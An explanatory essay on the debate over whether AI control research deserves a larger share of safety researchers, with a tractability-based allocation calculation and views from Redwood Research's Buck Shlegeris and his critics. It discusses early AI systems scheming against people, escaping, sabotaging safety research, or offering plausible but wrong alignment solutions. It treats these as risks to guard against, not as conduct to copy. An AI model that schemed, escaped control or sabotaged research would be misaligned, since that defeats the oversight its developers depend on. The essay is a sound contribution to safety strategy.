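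*The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that control addresses too small a part of the danger. Many researchers put the chance that an early, roughly human-level AI successfully schemes against people at between 2% and 20%. The essay accepts this range as sensible but argues that most of the risk comes from later, stronger systems. In its typical disaster, an early AI that isn't scheming produces a plausible but wrong solution to aligning superintelligence, and the company believes it.

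Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that these were reasonable limitations but did not show that control should receive less than about 20% of safety research. He thought stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly valuable, though not a complete plan.

A simple calculation shows how far apart these positions are. Under logarithmic returns, the value of one more researcher in a field is the field's scale times its tractability, divided by the number of people already working in it. The best split therefore assigns researchers in proportion to scale × tractability. Suppose control addresses a tenth of the total risk and alignment the other nine tenths. An even split is then right only if control is nine times as tractable as alignment. Control should get a fifth of the researchers if it is 2.25 times as tractable, and a tenth if the two are equally tractable.

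In 2025, the public tally listed 11 of 620 technical researchers at organisations devoted to control. That undercounted the people working on control, but putting even a tenth of researchers on it would still have been an increase. Someone who doubted Xu's even split could therefore have agreed that the next few researchers should go into control. The disagreement about the right share matters more now that Redwood has the money to grow.

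The calculation treats the two fields as separate, but control might also help with alignment. If researchers can safely use an AI they don't trust, they can have it work on aligning its successors. One critic of Xu's essay doubted that this would help much, because the hardest parts of alignment are philosophically confusing and people couldn't trust an unaligned AI's answers. A supporter of control replied that many useful parts of alignment don't have this problem, and suggested that huge amounts of AI labour spent on practical methods might cut the risk to a quarter. If that is even roughly right, control deserves credit for part of the other nine tenths.

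The same critic argued that control could also do harm, because better safeguards make AI more useful to companies, which would speed up the race and make a pause harder. The supporter was very sceptical that the next piece of control research would have much commercial value. Another critic thought control would gain little time unless someone also worked out how to use it to bring about a global halt or make unprecedented progress on the hard parts of alignment.

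Xu thinks that control research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and that people could do more of it at the last moment. Both would make control easier, but they would also make human research on it today less necessary, except for the preparation that later work will need.

About eight months after Shlegeris's reply, the critic who wrote *The Case Against AI Control Research* said that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not argued it out. He expected scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite. They disagree about the size of the danger, so showing that control research is tractable would not settle the matter.
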